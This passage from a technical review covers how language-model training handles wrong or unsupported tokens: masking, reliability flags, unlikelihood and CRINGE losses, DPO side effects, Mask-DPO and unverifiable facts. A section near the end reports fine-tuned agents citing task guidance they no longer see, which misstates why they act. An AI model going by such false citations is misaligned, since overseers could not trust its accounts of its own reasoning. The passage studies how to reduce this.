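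- A *predictable replacement* was a real word that fit the preceding text. A small language model ranked the possible next words, and the researchers chose one ranked between 10th and 50th. They skipped the top nine because these often included the original word or a close variant.

A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones. Judged by loss alone, the random replacements would seem to be much worse training data.

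Yuan and colleagues then put the same wrong tokens in the targets, the context, both or neither. They measured damage as the increase in loss on clean, unseen text compared with a model trained on clean text.

| Routing | The model reads | The model learns to predict | More damaging replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original text | Original text | – |
| Targets only | Original text | Corrupted text | Random |
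| Context only | Corrupted text | Original text | Predictable |
| Both | Corrupted text | Corrupted text | About equal |

Random and predictable replacement tokens did similar damage when used as both context and targets, even though random tokens did more damage than predictable ones as targets and less as context. Predictable tokens did more damage as context than as targets on 95.1% of 19,531 test passages, while random tokens did more damage as targets than as context on 99.6%.

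The reversal appeared in smaller and larger models, in longer training and in continued pretraining of Qwen3. The researchers repeated two settings with three random seeds each, and it appeared every time. With 10% of tokens replaced, random replacements raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.09 more than predictable ones when they were targets, and by 0.04 to 0.07 less when they were context. With 3% replaced, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01.

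A further experiment explains the reversal. The researchers independently varied how well the wrong tokens fit the preceding text and how well they fit the following text. When the model was trained to predict a wrong token, a better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage. When the token served as context, a better fit with the preceding text helped slightly if the token also fit the following text, and did harm if it didn't. The most harmful context tokens were therefore those that fit the preceding text but not the following text.

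Mistakes written by a language model often have this property. Yuan and colleagues had a model continue human text for 32 tokens, then switched back to the original text. When the model always chose its most likely token, the loss on the first human token afterward rose by 9.6, compared with 6.4 after 32 random tokens. In training, generated text also did more damage than random tokens as context, but less as a target. When it served as both, its total damage was lower, at 0.018 compared with 0.025 for random tokens.

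This result applies most directly to mistakes that the text never acknowledges. In the run with the bath brush, the next step responds to the wrong color, so the mistake is useful context for what follows. But a coding run can contain a wrong edit followed by steps that treat it as correct. Even if a developer found and masked the edit, the model would still learn from those later steps.

### Masking a token or marking it

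To find the best remedy for known errors, Yuan and colleagues gave the training software the exact position of every predictable replacement. One version masked the loss at those positions. Another kept the loss and added a reliability flag, a small learned vector that changes how the model represents the token as input. There was one vector for wrong tokens and another for all the rest. They measured success as

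damage recovered = (loss without remedy − loss with remedy) / (loss without remedy − loss with clean training)

A score of 100% would mean that the remedy undid all the damage, and a negative score that it made things worse.

| Remedy | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |

The mask didn't help, even though it covered exactly the intended tokens. It removed predictable errors as training targets, but the model still read them as context, where they did more damage. The mask also removed about a tenth of all training targets. Even a wrong word that fits the preceding text may teach the model something about which words are plausible there, so losing those targets could explain why masking made GPT-2 worse.

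The flag worked through the tokens' role as context, because the model could learn to give flagged tokens less weight when predicting later ones. On GPT-2, flags at random positions recovered none of the damage (−1%), so the benefit came from marking the right tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested the mask and the flag separately, so it is unknown whether using both would work better.

The positions of real errors aren't known perfectly, and a flag based on an unreliable detector would presumably recover less. The flag also doesn't protect the model during use, because every token then counts as reliable, including any mistakes the model has just written. The "go back" marker is more useful during use because the model learns to write it and can cancel its own mistakes.

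### Masking the whole of a teacher's reasoning

In answer-only supervision, the developer masks all of a larger model's written reasoning, right or wrong, and trains a smaller model only on the final answer. In relevance-ranking experiments by Singh and colleagues, this alone did worse than training on the full reasoning. When they also filtered part of the reasoning and moved it into the prompt, answer-only supervision beat training on the full reasoning by 2.2 to 3.1 points on all four models they tested.

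At test time, the smaller model writes its own reasoning without seeing any of the larger model's. Training hasn't directly taught it to produce the larger model's reasoning, so it relies on what it could already do. Its reasoning averaged 198 words, compared with 312 for the model trained by full imitation. It typically stated its first verdict 85% of the way through, compared with 37% for the other model, and it reversed a verdict in 5% of cases, compared with 16%. Full imitation seems to have taught the other model a habit of giving a verdict early and then reversing it.

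The results were less clear when the models ranked tables. On four benchmarks outside the training data, answer-only supervision averaged 90.5, full imitation 87.5, and training on answers with no reasoning in the context 85.0. Part of the lead over full imitation came from formatting, because up to 14.5% of the imitating model's outputs on a benchmark contained no readable ranking and scored zero. On four benchmarks closer to the training data, answer-only supervision led by about one point, but the imitating model led by 0.55 when its output limit was doubled.

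In mathematics, the method lowered accuracy in 23 of 29 comparisons, and the average change across all 29 was a drop of 5.9 points. A likely reason is that the steps of a solution are much of what a smaller model needs to learn, whereas judging relevance may depend more on abilities it already has.

In the ranking experiments, the training loss fell roughly tenfold at the start of the second pass through the data, while the loss on held-out examples barely changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorized answers to its training examples. Since the reasoning in the context can also reveal the answer, a very low training loss may be a poor measure of how well the model will reason by itself.

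### Mistakes the model makes by itself

A model can make mistakes even if it saw none in training. Ye and colleagues trained a model only on perfect solutions, and it still failed 22% of the problems in one of the hardest test sets. Masking mistakes would not have prevented these failures, because the training solutions contained none.

That model could partly detect its own mistakes but had not learned to correct them. Ye and colleagues could tell from its internal activity, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model made a mistake, this check was only about 60% accurate. They then had the model rewrite a step whenever the check indicated a mistake. This raised the model's accuracy on another of the hardest test sets only from 78% to 80%, whereas training on mistakes followed by corrections raised it to 95%.

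The kind of mistakes in the demonstrations also matters. Tao and colleagues' runs contain the mistakes of a much larger model, which may differ from those of the model in training. Chen and colleagues get closer to the trained model's own mistakes by using a fine-tuned version of the small model to make them. But a model's mistakes change as it learns. Early in Tao and colleagues' training, 39% of the 8B agent's failures came from not reproducing the bug. After the first pass through the data, this problem disappeared and running out of turns became common. Later, the main problems were wrong fixes and not finding the right code.

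RL can respond to these changes because it trains on the model's current attempts. Han and colleagues' RL stages no longer mask wrong first answers, and they reward a wrong answer less than a right one. This can make the model's own mistakes less likely, whereas masking someone else's mistakes only avoids making those mistakes more likely.

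## Penalizing bad spans instead of ignoring them

Masking a bad token stops the model from learning to write it there, but a model that learned the habit in pretraining will probably keep it. The unlikelihood loss goes further and trains the model against the token. If the model gives the token a probability of p, the loss is

L = −log(1 − p)

This penalty is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Developers apply it to the tokens they want to discourage and keep the ordinary loss, −log p, on the rest.

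### Where the probability goes

The gradient with respect to the model's raw scores (logits) gives the effect of one training step. Let c be the penalized token, with score a_c and probability p, and let j be any other token, with score aⱼ and probability pⱼ. Under the softmax, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as a_c rises and at a rate of −p·pⱼ as aⱼ rises. Multiplying each rate by the derivative of the loss, 1/(1 − p), gives

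∂L/∂a_c = p

∂L/∂aⱼ = −p·pⱼ/(1 − p)

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the penalized token's score in proportion to p and raises the other scores by the same total. Each alternative's share of the increase depends on the probability the model already assigns to it.

Suppose a model is summarizing a message that moves a meeting to Thursday, and the training summary wrongly says Friday. The table shows the effect of a single step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, when "Friday" starts at 10% and when it starts at 90%.

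| Next token | Start | Push | End | Start | Push | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" (penalized) | 10% | −0.10 | 8.7% | 90% | −0.90 | 69.5% |
| "Tuesday" (also wrong) | 60% | +0.07 | 61.8% | 6.7% | +0.60 | 23.1% |
| "Thursday" (right) | 20% | +0.02 | 19.7% | 2.2% | +0.20 | 5.2% |
| "noon" (also wrong) | 10% | +0.01 | 9.7% | 1.1% | +0.10 | 2.3% |

The push is nine times as strong when the model is confident in the wrong answer. Either way, "Tuesday" gains the most because the model already favored it over the other alternatives. When "Friday" starts at 10%, the right answer becomes slightly less likely. Its score rises, but the score of "Tuesday" rises more, and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

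A cruder penalty, called gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. Its downward push on a token with probability p is 1 − p, so it nears full strength as the token becomes rare, whereas the unlikelihood push fades. With "Friday" at 10%, one gradient ascent step against it would raise "Tuesday" from 60% to 73% and cut "Thursday" from 20% to 16%.

### Repetition, copying and contradiction

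Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. They first trained a model on Wikipedia articles with the standard loss and had it continue human text for 100 words, always choosing the most likely next word. On average, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

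They first penalized words that had already appeared at each position in the training text, while still training on the true next word, which reduced repetition to 28.3%. They then had the model write its own continuations and penalized words in repeated phrases. After 1,500 updates, half of them with this penalty, repetition fell to 5.8%, and to 1.3% with beam search, which compares several candidate continuations during generation. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred this model's text to the original's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

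In the first version, the training text supplies the right word at the same position, so the ordinary loss raises that word's probability while the penalty lowers the others. A labeled error usually comes without a correction, so its replacement depends on which other words were already likely under the model.

When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, the penalty reduced repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 46.0%. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity to 15.8, compared with 18.5 for the penalized model. Part of that gap may be because the penalized model got fewer updates on the ordinary loss.

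*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty to chat models. The researchers used pairs of statements labeled by whether the second contradicted the first. They penalized contradictions and trained normally on the rest. The table gives the perplexity of each kind of reply, where lower perplexity means the model gives the reply a higher probability.

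| Reply | Ordinary model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the statement, and from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Follows from the statement, but from another conversation | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 |

The ordinary model usually gave contradictions a higher probability than neutral replies, probably because they reused so many of the statement's words. The neutral reply had the higher probability in only 18% of pairs, and the penalty raised this to 78%. The penalty also made some good replies less likely, even though they were among the positive training examples. This side effect did not appear in a second test with whole conversations, where contradictions became less likely and both kinds of good reply became more likely.

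In the copying experiments, penalizing one fault made another worse. On a task where the model discusses a Wikipedia passage, 44.1% of the ordinary model's phrases were copied from the context, compared with 16.0% for humans. Penalizing copied phrases cut this to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalizing both reduced copying to 31.3% and repetition to 0.9%.

### Naming an alternative

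Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, compare each bad token with one specific alternative. Since the training data doesn't say what the model should have written, they sample the alternative from the model's own top predictions, leaving out the bad token. If the bad token has score s⁻ and the alternative has score s⁺, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ]

The loss pushes the bad token's score down and the alternative's score up by the same amount, p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ and p⁺ are their probabilities. It doesn't directly push any other score. Suppose the bad token, "Friday", starts at 10% and the method samples from the three alternatives in the table. It picks "Tuesday" two thirds of the time, but the push is larger when it picks a less likely token. On average, "Thursday", the right answer, gets 33% of the upward push, compared with 22% under unlikelihood.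 "Tuesday" still gets the most because the method samples the alternative from the model's own predictions.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on a 400-million-parameter chat model. They used one classifier to check whether replies to toxic messages were safe and another to check for contradictions.

| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
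| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated on the model's own replies | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% is somewhat inflated because the same classifier scored the safety test and labeled the model's replies for further training, although a separate toxicity tool also gave good results. The model may also have learned a stock response. All three of its published sample replies to toxic messages begin with "I'm sorry", and one then asks whether the user has any pets.

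### Penalties during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested unlikelihood training from the start of pretraining. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding private information, and following a style guide for Python code. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line of code. Unlikelihood training used the normal loss on segments that scored well and penalized every token in the rest.

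The results of unlikelihood depended heavily on the goal. On toxicity, it produced a large improvement and was by far the most robust method against prompts designed to elicit offensive text, but the model became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of comprehension. On private information, the model kept its accuracy on that test, but unlikelihood produced only a slight improvement and was the least robust method against prompts designed to elicit such information. On code, it improved style only slightly, and the model solved fewer programming problems than with any other method.

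The weak result on private information may have occurred because phone numbers and addresses are hard to predict. Their tokens start with low probabilities, so the penalty barely affects them. It acts more strongly on predictable words in the same sentence, which are usually harmless.

The best method overall was conditional training, which labels each segment as good or bad and asks for good text when the model is used. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and generally kept the abilities of an ordinary model, except on programming problems. Korbak and colleagues didn't test a plain loss mask. The closest method they tested gave bad segments less weight, which improved behavior only slightly and noticeably reduced the models' abilities.

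### When a penalty makes good text less likely

Researchers have since found that penalties can lower the probability of good text in much larger-scale training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and analyzes it for gradient ascent on a model whose probability is concentrated on a few outputs. Penalizing an unlikely output in such a model can reduce the probability of every output except the most likely one, and the effect is stronger when the penalized output is less likely.

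Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, penalizing the rejected one. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), the preferred response can also lose probability during training, even as the loss steadily improves. This is possible because DPO rewards making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen while both become less likely. In experiments with a single prompt and one-token responses, when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens whose probability rose most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

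*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same drop in probability on test data and also names similarity between the two responses as an important cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model was already unlikely to give. These responses have a small loss but can still produce large, noisy gradients.

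In RL, *SPS* (2026) argues that negative updates on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on the most likely one, which makes the model's attempts less varied. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured, at successive points in training, whether the positive and negative parts of each update moved the model toward the responses it would eventually give. In two RL methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly counteracted the positive part, which could instead help keep the model exploring. The two findings may be compatible, since a negative update can reduce variety in one step and still slow a larger loss of variety caused by rewarding successful attempts.

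Wang and colleagues also found that the effect can change during training. With DPO, the negative part at first moved the model away from its eventual responses to unfamiliar prompts, then toward them. When training used only penalties, the negative part moved the model toward its eventual responses throughout. Results from penalty-only experiments therefore may not carry over to training that combines penalties with good examples.

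### Penalizing labeled spans in fine-tuning

Most of those methods penalize whole responses, although a bad response often contains only a few bad words. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used translations in which professional translators had marked each error and its severity. One example translates a phrase as "a blessing in disguise" when it should be "a blessing in adversity". If the tokenizer splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise", only "dis" is a mistake, because "guise" is the right way to continue once the model has written "dis".

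A penalty on each token gets this backward. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 30% and "guise", coming after it, has 98%. Ordinary unlikelihood pushes their scores down by 0.30 and 0.98, so the harmless token gets more than three times the penalty. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the loss to the probability of the whole span, the product of its token probabilities:

L = −w log(1 − p_span)

where w is the severity, from 0.1 for minor punctuation to 5 for a major error. For a token with probability pₜ, the downward push is now

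w · p_span/(1 − p_span) · (1 − pₜ)

With w set to 1, this is 0.29 for "dis" and less than 0.01 for "guise". The formula also penalizes long spans only weakly. If ten tokens each have a probability of 50%, the span has a probability of about 0.1%, so each token gets a push of only about 0.0005.

The method also masks all correct tokens after the first error, because they continue a sentence that the model should no longer write. A translation usually continues as if there were no error, unlike the examples used to train an agent to recover from a mistake, where the later steps respond to it. Zhang and colleagues found that masking the correct tokens after an error greatly improved results in some settings.

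The experiments used 602-million-parameter models fine-tuned on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations. The method significantly beat ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on English–German and was always among the best on Chinese–English. Of the losses tried on the errors, unlikelihood worked best.

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan et al., 2025), four small models wrote about 112,000 summaries of news articles and conversations, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source didn't support. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the error-free summaries and penalized only the marked passages in the others. They compared unlikelihood, gradient ascent and a third method that trains a separate model on bad summaries and subtracts the resulting weight changes.

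All three methods made summaries more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning on only the error-free summaries did. Unlikelihood worked best and was the least sensitive to the penalty's weight, as we might expect from a penalty whose effect fades. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself, because the comparison model never saw the flawed summaries. A fairer comparison would keep those summaries, mask the marked passages and train on the rest. GPT-4o also helped judge the results, although two other automatic measures didn't rely on it.

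*Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same loss to reasoning. It trains normally on correct solutions and uses unlikelihood to make failed ones less likely. Because the label covers the whole solution, the loss also penalizes any correct steps before the mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) still uses token-level unlikelihood as a baseline. It compares this baseline with methods that also train the model on a suitable answer, since a penalty only specifies which answer to avoid.

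### Why a wrong label costs more

A labeler sometimes marks a good token as bad. If the model gives that token a probability of p, ordinary training would have pushed its score up by 1 − p. Masking the token removes that push, which is an error of 1 − p. Penalizing it also pushes the score down by p, so the total error is always 1. For "guise" at 98%, the error is 0.02 with a mask and 1 with a penalty, or 50 times as large. For a token at 10%, the errors are 0.9 and 1, so the choice makes little difference. Compared with masking, wrong penalties therefore do the most extra harm on predictable words, which the model had usually learned correctly.

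The same difference appears in what the model finally learns. Suppose a good token makes up a fraction t of what follows some context, and labelers wrongly mark a fraction f of its occurrences. If the penalty has weight α, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the token a probability of

q = t(1 − f) / (1 − tf + αtf)

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary mask. If t is 98% and labelers wrongly mark one occurrence in ten, the model learns a probability of 97.8% with the mask, 88.2% with a penalty of weight 1, and 63% with a penalty of weight 5. The mask does little harm because the remaining correct examples greatly outnumber the alternatives, while the penalty pushes the token's probability down at each wrongly marked occurrence.

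Widespread wrong labels can badly distort a model. In one experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalized random words, rather than repeated phrases, in the model's own continuations. Penalizing 10% of the words reduced repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%, perhaps because the text was so repetitive that many of the random penalties hit repeated words. Penalizing 90% left repetition at 43.4% and cut the number of different words the model used from 10,600 to 5,300.

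A developer can limit this damage by penalizing only the clearest cases and masking the doubtful ones. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues found in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) that penalizing borderline sentences slightly degraded the model, so they applied the unlikelihood loss only to sentences that a classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity.

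## Masking claims that cannot be verified

Suppose a training answer about a small village gives the year its church was built. If the prompt doesn't mention the year and the model never learned it in pretraining, the model can only guess. Training on the answer may teach the model this date, but may also teach it to produce a plausible date for any church. Masking the date would avoid both effects.

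The developer first has to decide which claims lack support. Some methods test whether a claim is true, others whether the model already knows it, and others whether it depends on text that the model will no longer see. The results can differ because a claim, such as the year of an event, may be correct but unknown to the model.

### Does training on unknown facts teach guessing?

The most direct evidence comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general chat data. To test what the base model knew, the researchers turned each factual claim in the training answers into five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one.

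They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, one keeping only known claims, one keeping equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one keeping only unknown claims. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results.

| Factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
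|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions trained on 302 refusals out of 2,079 examples. Those refusals had little effect when the other answers contained unknown claims, which is good evidence that training on such claims leads a model to guess. Accuracy was about the same with half of the claims unknown as with all of them, so the harm didn't grow steadily. Refusals also raised the first version's accuracy, because it declined to answer about many of the people it had learned least about.

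Training on unknown facts can also damage what a model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 questions it reliably answered and 8,000 it never answered correctly. Accuracy on other questions it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new answers. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Each answer in this dataset is a single fact, so masking the unknown answers would have much the same effect as leaving those examples out.

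To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each invented place belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After a million of these facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. The researchers argue that learned guessing would do similar harm in both cases, and conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

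This explains the loss of known facts better than it explains the missing refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Both effects are probably real. Accuracy on known questions is a weak test for guessing, because a model that has learned to answer every question can still be right about the ones it knows.

Interference can also be reduced without a mask. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output of an early snapshot of itself. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost all the new facts, which it would not have learned with a mask. Interference was also smaller on ordinary instruction data, where accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its starting value.

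### Masking sentences in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of whole answers, one preferred and one rejected, although either may mix true and false sentences. Call the preferred answer y⁺, the rejected one y⁻ and their shared prompt x. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before this training. Write

Δ(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

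for how much more likely an answer has become since then. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β [Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences, so Δ is too. DPO therefore encourages every sentence in the preferred answer and discourages every sentence in the rejected one, whether true or false.

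Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep only the terms that push in the right direction:

- Δ(y⁺) becomes a sum over the true sentences of the preferred answer.
- Δ(y⁻) becomes a sum over the false sentences of the rejected answer.

The masked sentences stay in the context. To build the training data, the model writes 32 answers to each question, and a checking model called ANAH-v2 compares every sentence with a reference document. Sentences that contradict the document or can't be confirmed from it count as false. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected answer.

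One of their test questions asks what a hei-tiki is. Here is how the two methods would treat an invented pair of answers.

| Answer | Sentence | Label | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | It is a Māori neck pendant. | True | Up | Up |
| Preferred | It is usually made of green stone. | True | Up | Up |
| Preferred | Only chiefs could wear it. | False | Up | Masked |
| Rejected | It is a Māori neck pendant. | True | Down | Masked |
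| Rejected | It is usually made of whalebone. | False | Down | Down |
| Rejected | It has the form of a bird. | False | Down | Down |

Under plain DPO, the two pushes on the shared first sentence cancel out. Mask-DPO makes that sentence more likely.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions. They tested it on 177 questions from the same dataset that covered topics absent from training, and on a separate set of biographies. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and also with FActScore, which splits an answer into small factual claims and checks each one. The table shows the share that each tool judged correct.

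| Test and checker | Before training | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, ANAH-v2 | 49.2% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| New topics, FActScore | 19.4% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 30.3% | – | 39.4% |

The mask's advantage over plain DPO is 9.1 points when measured with ANAH-v2, which also labeled the training data, but only 2.1 when measured with FActScore. On biographies, incorrect facts per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, an earlier DPO method without the mask, scored 38.0%, nearly as high as the masked method, and kept 15.9 correct facts per answer.

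Training on more topics helped the model on new topics, with the total number of questions held constant. The model scored 69.0% after training on one question about each of 2,682 topics and 65.0% after training on three questions about each of 894 topics.

One variation made the model worse than before training. To get more accurate preferred answers, Gu and colleagues showed the model the reference document while it wrote them, then left the document out in training. The score fell to 39.4%. The trained model wrote more correct sentences than the original (877 against 461) but also far more incorrect ones (1,347 against 476). Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the prompts used for the preferred and rejected answers. The result would also fit a model that had learned to give details without a source. Mask-DPO would not prevent this, because it masks a sentence in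 a preferred answer only if the sentence is false, and these details were often true.

### Masking unsupported facts in fine-tuning

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, masking doubtful facts has shown little benefit so far. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) splits chat answers into individual facts and scores each sentence for the risk that its facts are unsupported. It then masks risky facts and adds an unlikelihood penalty on some of them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74.0 on three factual tests with ordinary fine-tuning, 73.8 with the mask alone and 74.5 with the full method.

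These differences are too small to mean much, since changing only the weight of the penalty moved the average by up to 0.8 points. The tests also gave the model source text to use, so they are weak evidence of whether it invents facts from memory, which the mask should prevent.

The full method also doesn't penalize the riskiest facts. It applies the penalty only if the training token would remain the model's most likely token after losing a fraction of its probability equal to the risk. Suppose the token has a probability of 90% and the best alternative has 5%. At a risk of 0.5, the token would fall to 45% and the alternative would rise to 27.5%, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, they would be at 18% and 41%, so it doesn't. At a risk of 1, the penalty never applies, and the method only masks the token.

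Masking had a clearer effect in Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, who trained models to check their own answers. Each training example has the following steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related question, and the model answers that too.
3. The model answers the original question again.
4. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree.
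5. The example ends with the answer if they agree, or with a statement that the model doesn't know.

The mask covers any wrong answers in these steps, much as it covers wrong steps in an agent's run. Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models with and without the mask. With it, all eight gave more correct answers, by 3.3 percentage points on average. But five also gave more wrong answers, and wrong answers rose by an average of 1.8 points across all eight. For Gemma 3 4B, correct answers rose from 44.1% to 52.5% and wrong ones from 6.7% to 14.1%.

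The mask mostly made those five models answer more questions, and a larger share of their answers were wrong. One possible reason is that the mask made disagreement between the first and second answers rarer. When both answers were wrong, the mask excluded both from the loss, so the model got less training on second answers that contradict the first. Even so, every masked model gave far fewer wrong answers than it had before fine-tuning, when Gemma 3 4B answered 42.8% of the questions wrongly.

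### Sentences that depend on removed instructions

A claim can also lose its support when the developer edits the context. To teach an agent to follow a procedure unprompted, developers often have it complete tasks with written guidance in the prompt, then fine-tune it on those runs with the guidance removed. The runs may still contain sentences such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it", which refer to guidance that is no longer in the context.

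*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Depending on the model and task, 18% to 75% of the successful training runs referred to guidance that was later removed. After fine-tuning on these runs, the models cited missing guidance in 12% to 46% of test runs. Such citations make an agent harder to audit because they misstate the basis for its actions.

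On 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, asking the model not to mention the guidance raised the share of runs that referred to it from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model started to cite the request itself.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to find the sentences. It uses the model's internal representation of each sentence and how much less likely the sentence becomes when the guidance is removed. They then compared three treatments of the selected sentences:

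- *Down-weighting* kept at least a quarter of the loss on each token.
- *Masking* set the loss to zero but kept the masked tokens in the divisor.
- *Rewriting* had a larger model replace the sentence with one that makes sense without the guidance.

The table shows the share of test runs that cited missing guidance.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Down-weighted | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
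| 4B, WebShop | 46.0% | 28.4% | 3.4% | 13.2% |
| 9B, WebShop | 12.2% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 4B, ARC | 15.8% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 9B, ARC | 37.3% | 28.5% | 10.3% | 6.0% |

Masking didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. In the 4B model's WebShop runs, the mask covered 1.2% of the tokens. Masking a similar number of random sentences had no benefit (49.4%).

Down-weighting is weaker because it makes the habit rarer in the training signal without removing it. If half of the examples cite guidance at some point and those citations get a quarter of the usual weight, the loss is lowest when the model cites guidance there 20% of the time. Neither masking nor rewriting was consistently better. Rewriting gives the model a suitable sentence to learn, but it costs more. For the 9B model's 2,281 ARC runs, rewriting cost about $165, while masking cost nothing once the classifier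 was ready, though labeling the classifier's training data had cost $464.

Later RL reduced the problem but didn't solve it. After 60 updates that rewarded only task success, the models fine-tuned on unchanged runs still cited missing guidance at 69% to 86% of their earlier rates.

The mask probably worked better here than on doubtful facts because the models cited missing guidance in no more than 1.5% of runs before fine-tuning. Leaving those sentences out of the loss was enough to keep the behavior rare. Models learn to state doubtful facts during pretraining, and masking such statements in fine-tuning doesn't remove that behavior.

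### Errors that get past the mask

Later sentences can teach the model to build on a false claim even if the claim is masked, as can happen with a wrong edit in a coding run. Suppose a preferred answer falsely says that only chiefs could wear a hei-tiki, then adds, "For that reason, collectors prize it." Collectors do prize these pendants, so a checker might accept the second sentence. The mask would then cover only the first sentence, and training would encourage the model to give the false claim as the reason collectors prize them.

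Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving each sentence the highest risk score among itself and the sentences it directly depends on. But if a doubtful sentence supports a second and the second supports a third, the first sentence's risk doesn't carry over to the third unless the third also depends directly on the first. Altinisik and colleagues tested a stricter mask that covers everything up to the last wrong answer, but it had no consistent advantage over masking only the wrong answers.

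The checker's mistakes also become mistakes in the mask. Mask-DPO counts unverifiable sentences as false, so a true sentence that the reference document omits is not trained on in a preferred answer and is penalized in a rejected one. Liu and colleagues' classifier missed 30% of the relevant sentences in the 9B model's ARC runs, its lowest detection rate, and that model still cited missing guidance in 10% of tests. For the 4B model on ARC, nearly half of the sentences the classifier selected were fine, but this did little harm because the mask covered less than 0.1% of the tokens.

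A label that is accurate for one model may be wrong for another, because models have learned different facts. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by a Qwen model, it declined to answer 1.5% of questions, compared with 16% when they trained it on examples it had generated itself.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Masking an unsupported claim gives the model no example of what to write instead. Becker and colleagues' main comparison suggests how much this matters, although they changed the training answers rather than masking them. These are the results for the same 500 biographies.

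| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers to factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
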